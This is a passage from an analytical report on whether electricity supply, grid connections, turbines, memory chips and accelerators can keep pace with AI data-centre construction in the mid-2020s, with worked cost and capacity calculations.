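Construction since then has weakened part of his case. The IEA uses satellite images to track 93 large AI sites that companies are building or expanding, and Tom's Hardware reports that the sites' capacity grew from under 2 GW to 17 GW in two years. Running at half capacity, the extra 15 GW would use about 66 TWh a year, or about a seventh of all data-centre electricity in 2025. Epoch AI's count is similar, at 15.7 GW of IT power across 99 sites, but both counts rely on satellite images, so they may not be independent. Epoch AI says about 80% of its estimates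 for individual sites are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

In May 2025 Lovins wrote that signs of AI-driven demand had scarcely emerged in US electricity statistics, a claim that is much harder to maintain now. The satellite counts include only projects where work has begun, so they cannot refute his claim about sites that never get built. The 93 sites they cover should reach 50 GW when complete, about half of what all users were requesting from ERCOT alone in early 2025.

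McKinsey's *Powering AI* argues that overbuilding is unlikely and that the United States will probably be short of power in the near term, partly because the largest cloud companies increased their capital spending by about 50% a year from 2022 to 2026 while keeping strong profit margins. This evidence addresses Lovins's worry that customers will be unable to pay more than it addresses his worry about duplicate proposals, and McKinsey itself regards many connection requests as speculative.

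Some projects will also fail for reasons unrelated to demand. *A 'mismatch in timing'* (Arshad, 2026) reports that US voters rejected data-centre development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on 3 November 2026. The local utility permanently loses a cancelled project, but the developer may build elsewhere and only be delayed.

### Does demand exceed supply tenfold?

In November 2026 the insurance broker Howden published an analysis of data-centre power. TechRadar's article on it, *US data center power demand outpaces supply by 10x*, reported that demand "currently outstrips supply by ten times". Taken literally, this would mean data centres had a tenth of the power they needed.

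Howden compared growth rates. Since 2000, the power going to US data centres has risen by an average of 19% a year and grid capacity by 2%. The "ten times" figure is the ratio of these two rates, 9.5, rounded up. Arshad correctly describes it as a difference in speed.

Annual growth rates of 19% for data-centre capacity and 2% for grid capacity hold up reasonably well. TechRadar gives data centres' share of grid capacity as 0.1% in 2000 and 5% in 2025, and these rates would raise it from 0.1% to 4.7% over those 25 years. The Berkeley estimates, which measure electricity use instead of capacity, imply that data-centre use grew by about 18% a year between 2018 and 2023.

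Data centre demand is growing at a faster rate than the grid, but from a much smaller base. If data centres take 5% of grid capacity and their demand grows by 19% in a year, they need an extra 0.95% of that capacity, about half of the 2% that the grid adds. The spare capacity is smaller than this difference, because other customers need some of it too and a solar farm's rated output is not available at night. At the same rates, data centres would need more than the grid's entire yearly growth by about 2030, when their share passed 10.5%.

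Howden also calculated that data centres would have to get up to 58% of their power, or about 110 GW, from outside the grid to hold their share at 5% until then. The firm considers this unlikely. Growth of 19% in demand and 2% in the grid gives 54%, so the 58% figure must be based on slightly faster demand growth or slower grid growth. The 5% limit is also an assumption, since no physical law prevents a larger share.

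Comparisons of amounts show a shortage in some places, but one much smaller than tenfold. PJM has 78 GW of committed load and 36 GW of new generation in the pipeline, a ratio of about two to one, and the BloombergNEF forecast suggests that much of that load may not arrive by 2030. S&P Global's *Navigating US data center energy demand* finds that US grids have plenty of spare generating capacity for most of the year but face a crunch in the near term.

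The evidence suggests delays more than a ceiling. Kathryn Burke of the insurance firm Marsh told Arshad that she expected 50 to 60% of data-centre projects to take longer than the one to two years developers were counting on. A ceiling would mean the grid could not grow faster at any price, and the 2% average is weak evidence for that because utilities had little reason to build. US electricity consumption grew by only 0.1% between 2005 and 2020, according to a TS Lombard analysis cited in Verdict's *The great (energy) power grab*.

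## What holds up the supply of power to new sites, and can developers get round it?

A developer can build an AI data centre in one to two years, but in many places a grid connection takes five to ten. Both figures come from the IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026). Developers therefore choose sites largely by how soon they can get power, and a growing number plan to generate their own while they wait.

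### From choosing a site to switching it on

The first step is an interconnection study. The developer states how much power it wants and where, and engineers simulate the grid at its busiest hours with the new load added. If a line or transformer would overload, the utility has to upgrade it first. The grid operator quotes a price for the upgrades, and the developer decides whether to continue. In a second study, engineers work out the physical connection, and the developer gets another quote. The two sides then sign an agreement, and the utility starts building.

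New power plants go through a separate but similar process. The median US plant waited less than 20 months for a connection in 2005 and 55 months in 2023, according to Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026). For agreements signed in 2023, the studies and negotiations alone took a median of 34 months.

Withdrawals cause much of the delay. Applicants have abandoned 72% of the requests made since 2000. When a project drops out, the operator removes the upgrades it would have required from the model and may have to study later projects again. In one extreme case, a new study raised the upgrade bill of a 242 MW wind farm from $33.5 million to $99 million after the farm was running. Many operators now study projects in groups so that one withdrawal has less effect, but the backlog has kept growing.

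The site also needs transformers and switchgear (the breakers and switches that control circuits and isolate faults). Waits for large transformers have grown from months to years, according to Foley & Lardner's *The Great Power Up*. If the region is short of generation, somebody also has to build power plants. The data centre needs local permits throughout the process.

| Step | Typical wait | What money can do |
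|---|---|---|
| Grid studies and agreement | about 34 months (US power plants, 2023) | Very little, because operators take requests in order |
| Complete grid connection | 5 to 10 years in many places | Pay for upgrades, but seldom buy a place in the queue |
| Transformers | 2 to 3 years | Reserve early or outbid another buyer |
| Gas turbines | about 5 years | Reserve early, outbid another buyer or rent small units |
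| Local permits | no standard time | Pay for noise barriers or roads, though officials can still refuse |

These waits overlap, because a developer can order transformers before the study is finished, at the risk that the study may require different equipment. The longest wait sets the opening date, so a developer that pays extra to get its transformers a year early won't open any sooner if the new line takes seven years.

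Waits for power reach seven years in Northern Virginia, the world's largest data-centre market, according to *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, a 2025 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. One response is to build elsewhere, since training sites don't need to be close to users. CSIS cites projections that data-centre capacity will more than double in 29 states. Louisiana and Mississippi had almost no data-centre capacity before they attracted projects of several gigawatts.

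### PJM's queue and its prices

PJM, the grid that serves Northern Virginia, has the slowest queue for new power plants in the United States, according to Works in Progress. PJM holds auctions in which electricity suppliers pay power plants to guarantee they will be available when demand is high. In 2025 the suppliers paid $14.7 billion, up from $2.2 billion the year before, and PJM still could not buy enough capacity to meet projected demand.

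A price nearly seven times as high would normally bring in new power plants quickly, but in PJM new plants have to join the queue, where many gigawatts of renewable projects have been waiting for five years or more. Works in Progress calculates that connecting just 30% of those projects would have cut the cost of the auction by 63%, to about $5.4 billion.

Wholesale electricity prices in mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states kept rising in the first quarter of 2026, to 76% above their level a year earlier. Ostrovsky reports that an independent market monitor attributed up to a quarter of the increase to data centres. Some observers instead blame inflated demand forecasts, which would mean customers are partly paying for data centres that don't exist.

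PJM and two other large grids have proposed faster routes for the projects they consider most viable or most needed. Works in Progress favors auctioning places in the faster group, arguing that developers know more about their projects' chances than officials do. An auction would let developers pay to shorten their wait for a study, but it wouldn't reduce the time needed to build the lines.

### The Texas pause

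ERCOT, which runs the grid for most of Texas, has connected new power plants faster than any other US operator. It lets a plant start before the surrounding lines can carry its full output, provided the plant cuts back when they are congested. Texas also attracted more data centres than its process for large users could handle. By August 2026 large users had asked for 474 GW, about 90% of it for data centres. Many of these requests were speculative, but the rest still added up to a vast amount for the grid. *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit* (Casper, 2026) puts the grid's record peak at 91 GW.

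ERCOT planned to process the requests in groups, starting with a study called Batch Zero that would determine how much power each project could have. Most large users wanting to take part had to put up $50,000 per megawatt by 24 July, according to Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). For a 1 GW site that comes to $50 million, or roughly 0.1% of the cost of building the site, which is too little to deter a large technology company.

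On 3 August, before the study could begin, Governor Greg Abbott told ERCOT and the state's utility commission to stop approving data-centre connections until they had audited the projects. ERCOT postponed Batch Zero. The audit covers financing, ownership, power and water use, on-site generation and measures to protect neighbours, according to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers until energy, water usage audit* (2026). It will include up to 300 projects, according to Cobler's *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals* (14 August 2026). That is at most a sixth of the 1,800 or more projects that Casper counted as seeking connections.

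The order had no known end date, and *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections And Calls For Verification* (National Law Review, 2026) advised lenders to plan for open-ended delays. The audit still concerned dealmakers on 9 November, when *How Power Grid Delays Are Reshaping Data Center Deals* (Furman, Zavodnick and Brum, 2026) opened with it. It is unclear whether approvals have resumed since.

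Developers can probably avoid the pause in two ways. They can build in one of the about 50 Texas counties outside ERCOT's territory, or they can run a site entirely on its own generators, which may not require ERCOT's approval. Both options would favour developers that already have land in those counties or their own turbines, and the others cannot pay to avoid the delay.

### Local opposition

Permits can hold up a project even where the grid has room. In the second quarter of 2025, opposition and concerns about local effects blocked or delayed 20 US projects worth $98 billion, according to Data Center Watch figures cited by the IEA. Latitude Media's *As ChatGPT turns three, something is amiss at the AI energy nexus* gives another Data Center Watch count of at least 16 projects worth $64 billion. Both counts combine delays with refusals, so they don't show how much capacity was permanently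 lost.

Residents object to higher electricity bills, noise, water use and the loss of farmland. Latitude Media reports that officials in Georgia, Illinois, Tennessee, Missouri and Idaho have turned to data-centre moratoria, sometimes before any developer has applied. By August 2026, opponents of such moratoria had challenged them in court as unconstitutional, according to a Heatmap headline in Faster, Please!'s *FP Week in Review 46*. Data centres' defeats in local votes on 3 November suggest that more restrictions will follow.

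A blocked developer can usually build elsewhere, so local bans would limit total growth only if they spread to most places with available power. The Texas pause matters more than a county moratorium because many developers had chosen Texas as their alternative to Virginia.

### What expensive power would cost

Developers have good reason to pay for faster power, because electricity is a small share of a data centre's cost. Suppose a 1 GW data centre costs $32 billion, close to the Epoch AI estimate of $30 billion used earlier, and its owner writes that off over five years, at $6.4 billion a year. Running at full power, the site uses 8.76 million megawatt-hours a year. At $60 per megawatt-hour, roughly the lowest price for large industrial users in states such as Texas and Louisiana, the electricity costs $526 million a year, or 8% of the combined cost of capital and electricity.

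| Price per MWh | Electricity per year | Total per year | Electricity's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | $0.53 billion | $6.9 billion | 8% |
| $120 | $1.05 billion | $7.5 billion | 14% |
| $200 | $1.75 billion | $8.2 billion | 21% |

Doubling the price of electricity therefore raises the total by only about 8%. The calculation leaves out staff, maintenance and interest, and assumes the buildings wear out as fast as the chips. With electricity priced at $60, the IEA's higher capital cost of $40–50 billion per gigawatt would reduce electricity's share of the total to 5–6%.

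Delay costs far more. If a finished site's chips sit idle for lack of power, each month wastes $533 million of capital, slightly more than a year of electricity at $60 per megawatt-hour. A developer that has not yet bought its chips loses less, but it still misses out on revenue.

### Gas plants on site

The best-known example is xAI's Colossus 1 in Memphis. It could reportedly draw only 8 MW from the grid when it opened in 2024, so the company installed 422 MW of gas turbines, then scaled them down when a 150 MW grid connection became available. CSIS notes that these portable generators cost far more to run than a large power plant. They also worsened local air quality. Ostrovsky cites a University of Tennessee analysis that found spikes in nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate lung disease, in nearby neighbourhoods.

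A data centre that relies entirely on its own turbines needs many spares. Data centres typically aim to have power at least 99.999% of the time, which allows about five minutes of interruption a year. A gas turbine is available for only 85 to 95% of the year because of breakdowns and maintenance. If a site had ten 100 MW turbines, each available 95% of the time, all ten would be available at once only 60% of the time. The IEA estimates that a 1 GW site needs 1.3 to 1.7 GW of turbines or more. At the IEA's prices of $1,450 to $2,500 per kilowatt, those turbines would cost roughly $2 to 4 billion. Spare turbines don't help if the gas pipeline fails, so the site may also need stored fuel.

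Turbines also change their output too slowly to follow AI workloads, so batteries have to cover sudden changes in demand. In one documented case, part of a training site went from drawing 6 MW to 30 MW in a quarter of a second. A typical fast-starting turbine takes about five minutes to reach full output from a standstill, and once running can change its output by about half its capacity per minute.

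All this makes on-site power expensive. Even with very reliable turbines and cheap gas, it costs more than grid power in much of the United States. With turbines at 85% availability, the IEA puts the cost at $180 to $220 per megawatt-hour. At $200, a 1 GW site would pay about $1.2 billion a year more than at $60. Leaving the site's capital idle for a little over two months would cost about the same, so a developer with finished chips would gain by paying the premium for a year if the site could open even three months earlier. In Europe, where gas is more expensive, the cost could approach $300, and developers have built few such plants.

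The larger obstacle is getting turbines. US buyers ordered about 54 GW of them in 2025, and buyers elsewhere accounted for nearly 60% of the world market, which implies total orders of around 130 GW. That is more than twice the 50 to 60 GW that the leading manufacturers can make in a year. Only about a tenth of the US orders were directly for data centres.

If a developer outbids a utility for a turbine, the utility waits longer, and the grid may get its new power plant later. The total supply of turbines grows only when manufacturers expand, and few foundries can make the heat-resistant alloys and coatings that advanced turbines need, according to Lightwave's *AI drives data center power investment surge says International Energy Agency*. Large piston engines are another option, but Foley & Lardner describe that market as tight too. Developers who have already ordered equipment can open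 early, but those ordering now may wait as long as they would for a grid connection.

The IEA used satellite images to track 50 GW of proposed on-site generation for data centres. In February 2026, three quarters of it had not reached site preparation, compared with nearly 90% a year earlier, and the completed share had stayed at about 5%. The agency expects 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas worldwide by 2030. Because some of the turbines would be spares, this would supply 9 to 20 GW of data centres. In the United States, on-site projects would cover only 6 to 13% of the growth in data-centre capacity.

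### Solar with batteries

Solar panels and batteries can be mass-produced and are quick to install. Cipher's *Here are four fast solutions in the current 'race' for power*, which draws on interviews with former officials of both US parties, calls them the obvious fast and cheap answer. Developers who use them avoid the queue for turbines, and can also avoid the queue for a grid connection if they put them beside the data centre.

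The solar plant has to be very large. In a sunny place, panels produce about a fifth of their rated output on average, so a constant 1 GW needs about 5 GW of panels. With eight hours of good sunlight a day, batteries have to cover the other 16, which takes 16 GWh of storage. At assumed prices of $1 per watt for panels and $200 per kilowatt-hour for batteries, the system costs about $8 billion. Spread over 20 years at 7% interest, that is roughly $90 per megawatt-hour, less than half the cost of power from the less reliable gas plants above.

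This simple design would fail in a cloudy week or in winter, when the panels produce less than average. Covering those periods with solar alone would take far more panels and storage, so a realistic site would add gas generators and run them occasionally. It would still need turbines or engines, but much less fuel. The site would also need a lot of land, which rules out many locations near cities.

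Most technology companies buy solar power from farms elsewhere on the grid. These contracts pay for new generation, but the data centre still needs a grid connection. The farms also add less supply at times of greatest need than their rated capacity suggests. In its planning, PJM counts on only 13% of that capacity, compared with 78% for gas and 95% for nuclear, according to CSIS.

### Reopened and new reactors

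Reopening a closed nuclear plant is faster than building one, but few are suitable. In 2025 CSIS identified three candidates that would together provide about 2.2 GW: Palisades in Michigan (800 MW), Three Mile Island Unit 1 in Pennsylvania (835 MW) and Duane Arnold in Iowa (600 MW). Palisades was due to return as early as October 2025 and Three Mile Island in 2028, while Duane Arnold's owner had not made a final decision. Work to dismantle the other closed US reactors had gone too far to reverse. Upgrades to working reactors could add about 3 GW more.

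New reactors could supply much more power, but later. By the end of 2025, data-centre companies had signed conditional agreements to buy power from 45 GW of small modular reactors, up from 25 GW a year earlier. These reactors are designed to be built repeatedly in factories. The IEA expects the first around 2030, but CSIS expects them to make a significant contribution only by the mid-2030s, because early units will need design changes.

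New nuclear plants take too long to build to power a site that has to open in 2028. Price is again a lesser obstacle. The IEA calculates that an AI data centre costs five to ten times as much per kilowatt as a nuclear plant, which implies $4 billion to $10 billion for 1 GW of nuclear capacity. First projects often run over budget, but even at double that cost, a plant would cost less than the chips and buildings it powered.

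### Using less power at peak times

A data centre could also get connected sooner by agreeing to cut its consumption when the grid is full. According to CSIS's *Power Access for AI*, planners generally assume that large sites will draw full power when the grid is under the most strain, which leads to costly upgrades and long waits. But grids peak for only a few hours a year. In 2024, 42% of ERCOT's capacity went unused for half the time.

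Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated that the US grid could accept 76 GW of new demand if the new users avoided those hours by giving up 0.25% of their yearly consumption, as described in Hyperdimensional's *Out of Thin Air*. The estimate rises to 126 GW with larger cuts. A 0.25% cut equals about 22 hours of complete shutdown a year, or 44 hours at half power. For the 1 GW site in the calculation above, it would waste about $16 million of capital a year, the cost of a single day's delay.

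The estimate assumes that every new user cuts its demand whenever the grid needs it, and that existing plants can run for more hours to supply the rest of the year. It covers spare capacity across whole grid regions, so a particular site may still sit behind a congested line and either need the upgrade anyway or have to cut back more often. The 76 GW is therefore closer to an upper bound on what flexibility could deliver than to a forecast.

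Some workloads are also harder to cut back than others. A developer can pause a training run after saving its progress, but all the chips in the run have to stop together. Inference serves people who expect an answer, so to cut it back an operator has to send their requests to another region or make them wait. Ostrovsky points out that data centres would already be doing this if it were easy.

Backup power could let the chips keep running while the site draws less from the grid. Diesel generators are poorly suited to this because of the emissions limits described earlier. Batteries suit it better because peaks are short. A 1 GW site could cover a four-hour peak with 4 gigawatt-hours of storage, a quarter of what the solar design needed. The IEA expects battery storage at data centres, beyond ordinary emergency backup, to grow from about 5 GW to 20–25 GW by 2030.

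Developers also need a reason to cut demand when power is scarce, and CSIS found no US framework that rewards large users for doing so. The IEA recommends offering them faster connections in return. Goldman Sachs' *Bridging the Gap* makes a similar case for flexible data centres, noting that new US capacity can take a decade to build. Power plants can already choose a faster connection without a guarantee, but plants making up 87% of the generating capacity in the queue have chosen the slower, guaranteed one, partly because plants without it lose payments for being available at peaks. A data-centre developer losing half a billion dollars a month would probably choose the faster connection.

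### Is power less of a bottleneck than people think?

Anson Ho and three colleagues at Epoch AI argued in December 2025 that developers can get round the limits on power supply. Their article appeared in Epoch AI's newsletter *Gradient Updates*, whose posts give their authors' views and not necessarily the institute's. Ostrovsky made a similar case in July 2026. He attributes the flat US electricity generation of recent decades to flat demand, and argues that companies able to pay for chips can probably pay for power too. They can use gas turbines, solar power and flexible demand where the grid is slow to supply power.

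CSIS took the opposite view in 2025, calling electricity supply "the most acutely binding constraint" on US computing capacity. It argued that the country had effectively no spare generating capacity. Rated capacity had grown by 172 GW since 2010, but much of the growth was wind and solar, which planners discount heavily, and dependable coal plants had closed. Every new gigawatt of data centres would therefore need a matching gigawatt of dependable supply in the same region. Keeping old coal plants open would help for a while, but 70% of the coal fleet was at least 40 years old.

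Works in Progress agrees with CSIS that power is the main bottleneck but disagrees about the cause. It argues that America has enough electricity but cannot deliver it to data centres, because both they and new power plants are stuck in queues. The Duke estimate helps to reconcile the two positions. The shortage CSIS describes applies to the few hours when demand peaks, while Works in Progress is describing the rest of the year. A data centre that needs full power at all times faces that shortage, but one that can use less at peak times mostly faces the queue.

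Ostrovsky cites Colossus 1 as evidence that a determined company can get power within months, while CSIS cites it as evidence of how scarce grid power had become, since xAI was willing to pay so much to avoid waiting. Both can be right, but the example is a weak guide to what others can do now. A few hundred megawatts of portable turbines were available to a company that moved early in 2024. Supplying 20 GW this way would take more than a third of a year's worldwide turbine production, even without spares.

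Construction so far favours Epoch AI's view for the largest companies, whose first gigawatt-scale sites ran months late, not years. But this evidence covers only sites that got power. Satellite counts of construction leave out projects still waiting for a study in Virginia or an audit in Texas, and those that developers abandoned because they couldn't get a connection.

The IEA's forecast falls between the two views. The agency has kept its central projection for 2030 almost unchanged despite the surge in investment, because shortages of equipment and grid connections make faster growth less likely. It expects those limits to loosen after 2030 as manufacturers expand and grids catch up. In that case, the power shortage would delay some sites by several years and raise costs for others.

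## Can enough processors and memory chips be made?

A data centre that has secured power still needs accelerators. Every accelerator passes through a chain of factories, and at most stages only one to three companies supply nearly the whole world. In 2026, memory is the scarcest product of that chain. The shortage raises the cost of AI computing and limits how many accelerators their designers can ship, though shipments are still growing quickly.

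### From the lithography machine to the rack

Processors and memory both start as silicon wafers, thin discs usually 300 millimetres across. Factories build the circuits in layers, using lithography machines that project each layer's pattern onto the wafer with light. The finest layers require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines.

TSMC in Taiwan makes the processor wafers for the leading AI chips and cuts them into pieces called dies. A die can't be larger than about 850 square millimetres, so each of Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators combines two.

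SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make the HBM by stacking dies of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. TSMC then mounts the processor dies and HBM stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin piece of silicon with dense wiring. A Blackwell accelerator has two processor dies and eight HBM stacks.

Contract manufacturers then assemble the accelerators into servers and racks. This stage has more suppliers, but some parts are scarce. Coherent, which makes optical components for moving data, has filled nearly all its capacity for 2027, and some customers are reserving capacity for 2028, according to the Bulgarian news site Fakti.bg.

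Most of the supply figures in the table come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). They show how much of each component is used by the four largest US designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD).

| Stage | Suppliers | State of supply | Adding capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | ASML | Processor and memory factories both need them | Memory buyers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's machines |
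| Processor wafers | TSMC | The four designers used about 11% of leading-edge capacity in 2024 and 2025 | About 2 years to upgrade a factory, 4 to 5 to build one |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Effectively sold out | Several years for a new plant |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | The four designers use 80 to 85% of CoWoS | TSMC expanded enough in 2025 to ease a shortage |
| Racks | Several contract manufacturers | Some optical parts nearly sold out for 2027 | Depends on the scarcest part |

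SK Hynix's first US factory shows how long a new memory plant can take. The company broke ground in Indiana in August 2026. The plant should make the state a key US base for HBM production by 2030, according to *SK海力士CEO预计存储芯片短缺将持续至2030年* (2026) on the Chinese financial site 东方财富网.

### How many accelerators are shipping

Nvidia will make about 5.9 million AI chips in 2026, according to Epoch AI's median estimate, compared with the 4.5 million it sold in 2025. The 2026 chips would have the combined computing power of 23 million H100s, or nearly four H100s per chip.

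Google's TPUs are the main alternative to Nvidia's chips. Broadcom, which supplies most of them, shipped roughly 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026, about 65% more than in the second, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The computing capacity shipped doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents because the newer chips are also more powerful. That is about a third of Nvidia's average quarterly output for the year, 5.75 million H100-equivalents. The ratio for the third quarter alone was probably lower, since Nvidia's shipments have been rising through the year.

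Recent revenue suggests that Nvidia and Broadcom will both keep growing. Fakti.bg reports that Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $96.2 billion to $107.6 billion. Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* reports that Broadcom's AI chip revenue more than tripled in a year to $16.7 billion, and that the company expected $21.7 billion in the following quarter. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom has also arranged financing with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone for more than 20 GW of computing for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028.

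A rough count of parts shows why processor wafers have been easier to get than memory. About 60 dies of the largest size fit on one wafer, so if each of Nvidia's 5.9 million chips had two such dies and none were defective, the company would need about 200,000 wafers a year. Defects raise that number, but Nvidia can outbid other buyers for wafers. At eight stacks per chip, it would also need about 47 million stacks of HBM, but HBM has few buyers outside AI for Nvidia to outbid.

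### How the shortage moved from packaging to memory

In late 2024 and early 2025, the four designers used nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS capacity. TSMC added capacity during 2025, and packaging became easier to get. HBM then became scarce, and by the second half of the year the four designers were using almost all of the supply.

New US export controls also explain part of the rise in the American designers' share of HBM. China was a major buyer until the end of 2024, and Samsung alone shipped about 7 million stacks there that December. The controls then closed off most of the Chinese market, which would have raised the American designers' share even if they had bought no more than before. Better evidence of a shortage is that all three suppliers have effectively sold out, and large customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix.

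Costs moved the same way. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that memory had grown from 52% of the four designers' spending on chip components in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, while packaging fell from 19% to 15%. Memory's share in late 2025 could be 60 to 67% if only the cost of memory is uncertain, or 54 to 73% if the costs of all components are wrong in the directions that change the share most. Total spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase.

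Memory makes up a much smaller share of a chip's price than of its production cost. Nvidia's B200 costs about $6,400 to produce, half of it for memory, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Its successor, the B300, sells for roughly $40,000. At a similar price, doubling the B200's memory cost would add about $3,200, or 8%, which Nvidia could absorb or pass on.

Newer memory will cost more. The market researcher TrendForce expects HBM4, the latest generation, to cost between $3 and $5.50 per gigabit in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). At those prices, 288 gigabytes (2,304 gigabits) of HBM4, the amount of memory in a B300, would cost about $6,900 to $12,700, at least as much as a whole B200 costs to make. A designer with Nvidia's margins would still rather pay that than leave its processors unsold, so the number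 of memory stacks available is a harder limit than their price.

Capacity at other stages could become scarce again. Epoch AI expects advanced processor wafers to be a more serious bottleneck over the next few years, as Nvidia's Rubin chips move to TSMC's 3-nanometre process. TSMC also plans to enlarge its packages from 5.5 times the size of the largest die in 2026 to 14 times in 2028. By area alone, a 300-millimetre wafer has room for about 15 packages of the first size and 5 of the second. Each larger package does more computing, but TSMC will need many more wafers to package the same number of accelerators.

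### Why memory speed limits inference

A language model produces its answer one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it. For every token, the chip has to read the model's active parameters, the ones used to produce that token, from memory. If these take up 100 GB and the memory delivers 8,000 GB per second, as a B300's does, each read takes 0.0125 seconds. A single user can therefore get at most 80 tokens a second, however fast the processor is.

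The processor is idle for most of that time. If each parameter takes up 4 bits, 100 GB holds 200 billion of them. At about two operations per parameter, a token takes 4 × 10¹¹ FLOP. The B300 can perform up to 1.35 × 10¹⁶ operations a second on 4-bit numbers, enough for about 34,000 tokens. One user therefore uses about 0.2% of its arithmetic capacity.

Operators make better use of the chip by serving many people together, because one reading of the parameters can produce a token for each of them. The chip must also keep a key-value (KV) cache for each user, which stores the results of processing the conversation so far. If each cache takes up 2 GB and the chip reads all of it for every token, the speeds are:

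| Users served together | Data read per step | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 102 GB | 78 | 78 |
| 10 | 120 GB | 67 | 670 |
| 50 | 200 GB | 40 | 2,000 |
| 90 | 280 GB | 29 | 2,600 |

Ninety users almost fill the B300's memory but use less than a tenth of its arithmetic capacity. A faster processor would not speed up their answers, but faster memory would. Larger memory would let the chip serve more users or handle longer conversations.

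The example is simplified. Many models use different parameters for different tokens, so the chip has to read more parameters to serve a group of users than to serve one. Operators also split large models across several chips that read their parts at the same time. This can raise the speed of a single stream well above 80 tokens a second, but it requires more chips and more communication between them.

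Training depends less on memory speed because it processes many tokens each time it reads the parameters. The same is true of prefill, the first stage of inference, in which the model processes the user's prompt. A shortage of memory bandwidth therefore limits serving answers more than training, although both need HBM. The growing gap between processor and memory speeds, known as the memory wall, predates today's language models by decades.

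### How HBM makes ordinary memory scarce

HBM and ordinary DRAM compete for the same wafers. A gigabyte of HBM uses more wafer area than a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM, because its dies need space for vertical connections and because one bad layer can ruin the whole stack. For example, if each of 12 layers has a 99% chance of working after stacking, about 11% of stacks will fail.

Suppose a gigabyte of HBM takes three times as much wafer area as a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM. A manufacturer that moves 10% of its wafers to HBM then makes 10% less ordinary memory. The added HBM replaces only a third of the lost gigabytes, so total output falls by nearly 7%.

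AI has also increased demand for ordinary memory. KV caches have grown too large to fit in HBM, so operators spread them over HBM, ordinary DRAM and solid-state drives, as SK Hynix's head of development explained in The Korea Times' *SK hynix projects AI infrastructure performance to grow 20-fold by 2030* (2026).

DRAM contract prices rose about 80% in the second quarter of 2026 and 40% in the third, and TrendForce expected another 20% in the fourth, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *AI 需求旺盛致内存供应紧张，集邦咨询预估 2026Q4 DRAM 合约价环比涨 20%*. Together these increases would triple the price in nine months. The rise is expected to slow in the fourth quarter partly because some long-term contracts cap prices and some customers can't afford more.

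DRAM manufacturers took in $192.6 billion in the third quarter, almost 1.8 times Nvidia's latest quarterly revenue. Samsung had 37.8% of the market, SK Hynix 28.7% and Micron 20.6%, according to *TrendForce：北美CSP追加訂單驅動 第3季DRAM產業營收季增24.5%*, an article from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網.

The largest cloud companies are paying much of the cost of memory. In August, TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimated that DRAM and flash memory would take up 47% of their capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. It forecast that their total capital spending would grow by 98% in 2026 and 50% in 2027. For every $100 the companies spent in 2025, they would spend $198 in 2026, with $105 left after memory, and $297 in 2027, with $95 left. Their budget for processors, buildings and power equipment would therefore shrink by about a tenth in 2027, even as total spending grew by half.

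That forecast may be too high, because price increases have slowed since August. If it is roughly right, record spending on AI will buy much less additional computing than it seems to.

Makers of phones, PCs and game consoles have less money to compete for memory and have been raising their prices. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, thinks more of the memory should go to data centres. In The Indian Express' *‘Terrible’ to have RAM sitting in PCs*, he argues that DRAM in a personal computer is in use only 5% of the time. His argument leaves out what people use their computers for, but it explains how AI companies can justify paying more per gigabyte, since a chip that serves users all day earns more from the same memory.

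Designers can also use less memory per chip. Nvidia is reportedly considering HBM stacks of 8 layers instead of 12 for its Rubin Ultra accelerator. IT之家 reports that this would cut each accelerator's memory by a third and let the same supply of DRAM dies support 50% more accelerators. It would also make each gigabit 10 to 20% more expensive, because every stack needs a base die regardless of how many layers it has. In the example above, cutting the memory from 288 to 192 GB would leave room for only 46 users. The change would therefore help Nvidia sell more processors without adding much capacity for memory-limited inference.

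### When will the memory shortage end?

SK Hynix has extended its shortage forecast by three years. In October 2025 it expected HBM to stay scarce through 2027, according to The Asia Business Daily's *[Conference Call] SK Hynix* (2025). Asianet Newsable's *SK hynix open to more US investment, sees chip shortage until 2030* reports that by August 2026 its chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, was predicting a shortage of memory chips until the end of 2030, with supply and demand in better balance afterwards. The company repeated the forecast with its October results, blaming the difficulty of the most advanced processes and the time needed to build factories, according to TechRadar's *'Supply shortage to persist through 2030'*.

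Other forecasters expect relief sooner:

| Forecaster | Forecast |
|---|---|
| SK Hynix, October 2025 | HBM scarce through 2027 |
| SK Hynix, August and October 2026 | Memory scarce through 2030 |
| Counterpoint, November 2026 | Memory prices stable from around mid-2027 |
| TrendForce, main case | Ordinary DRAM prices flat in late 2027, falling in 2028 |
| TrendForce, pessimistic case | Ordinary DRAM prices falling from the fourth quarter of 2027 |

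These forecasts partly cover different products. Ordinary DRAM could become cheaper while HBM stays scarce, especially if manufacturers keep moving wafers to HBM. SK Hynix also benefits when customers expect shortages to last, because they sign longer contracts at higher prices.

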